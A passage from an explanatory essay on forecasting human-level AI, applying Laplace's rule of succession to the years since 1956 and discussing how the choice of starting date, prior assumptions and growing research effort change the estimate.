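The studies also measure mainly one kind of error. Nearly all the forecasts in them predicted that something would happen, so the studies can reveal false hopes like fusion power. A technology that arrived although experts had dismissed it, or had never thought of it, doesn't lower anyone's score. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their work. Even if done perfectly, these studies would not show how often scientists make the mistake that people attribute to Rutherford.

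### An estimate from seventy years of failure

When the details of a case don't settle the question, forecasters can take the *outside view* and estimate from how similar cases turned out. Armstrong and colleagues note that this has improved accuracy in some fields, but that people seldom justify their choice of cases. Comparing AI with aeroplanes, for example, gives a much earlier date than comparing it with fusion.

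A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids that choice by using only the technology's own history. It assumes that success has the same unknown chance *p* every year, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. The estimate then follows in three steps:

1. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1).
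2. In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years also fail, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success in those years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Seventy years passed between the Dartmouth summer of 1956 and 2026. If nobody has built human-level AI in that time, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4 per cent, that someone will build it in the next year, and 20/91, or about 22 per cent, that someone will within twenty years. The chance reaches one half after 71 years, in 2097.

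It makes little difference whether we count in years or months, but the starting date matters a great deal:

| Counting from | Years of failure | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine, 1843 | 183 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Turing's paper, 1950 | 76 | 1.3% | 21% |
| The Dartmouth summer, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 22% |
| Neural networks' success with photographs, 2012 | 14 | 6.3% | 57% |

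A sceptic can defend choosing the first row, and an enthusiast can defend choosing the last. But nobody was trying to build a thinking machine for most of the nineteenth century, and it is odd to ignore everything researchers tried before 2012.

The starting assumption is strange too. Before any attempt, when *n* is 0, the rule gives an even chance of success in the first year, which is bolder than anything the Dartmouth proposers promised. It also rules out permanent failure, because the chance of eventual success approaches 100 per cent. If we instead start with an even chance that human-level AI is impossible and apply Laplace's assumption to the other half, seventy years of failure leave only a 1 in 72 chance that it is possible. This isn't a good reason to believe it is impossible. The number is so low because Laplace's assumption made early success so likely, and a more modest expectation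 in 1956 would have left a much higher chance of later success.

The rule also treats every year as an equal attempt, although far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If effort doubles every decade and the first decade counts as one attempt, the seven decades so far contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 attempts, and the next two will contain 128 + 256 = 384. The chance of success in the next twenty years then rises from 22 per cent to 384/512, or 75 per cent. The doubling is invented, and the figure would be lower if the remaining problems are harder than those already solved. But the example shows how much the forecast depends on what we count as an attempt.

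Finally, the rule takes no account of progress short of the goal. Governments began serious work on fusion power in the early 1950s, so the rule gives almost the same odds for fusion as for human-level AI. It would have given the same odds for AI in 2026 if the best programs still played only checkers. Unless we count what machines can already do as human-level AI, the rule treats the year in which they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis as one more year of failure, and slightly lowers its estimate for the next year.
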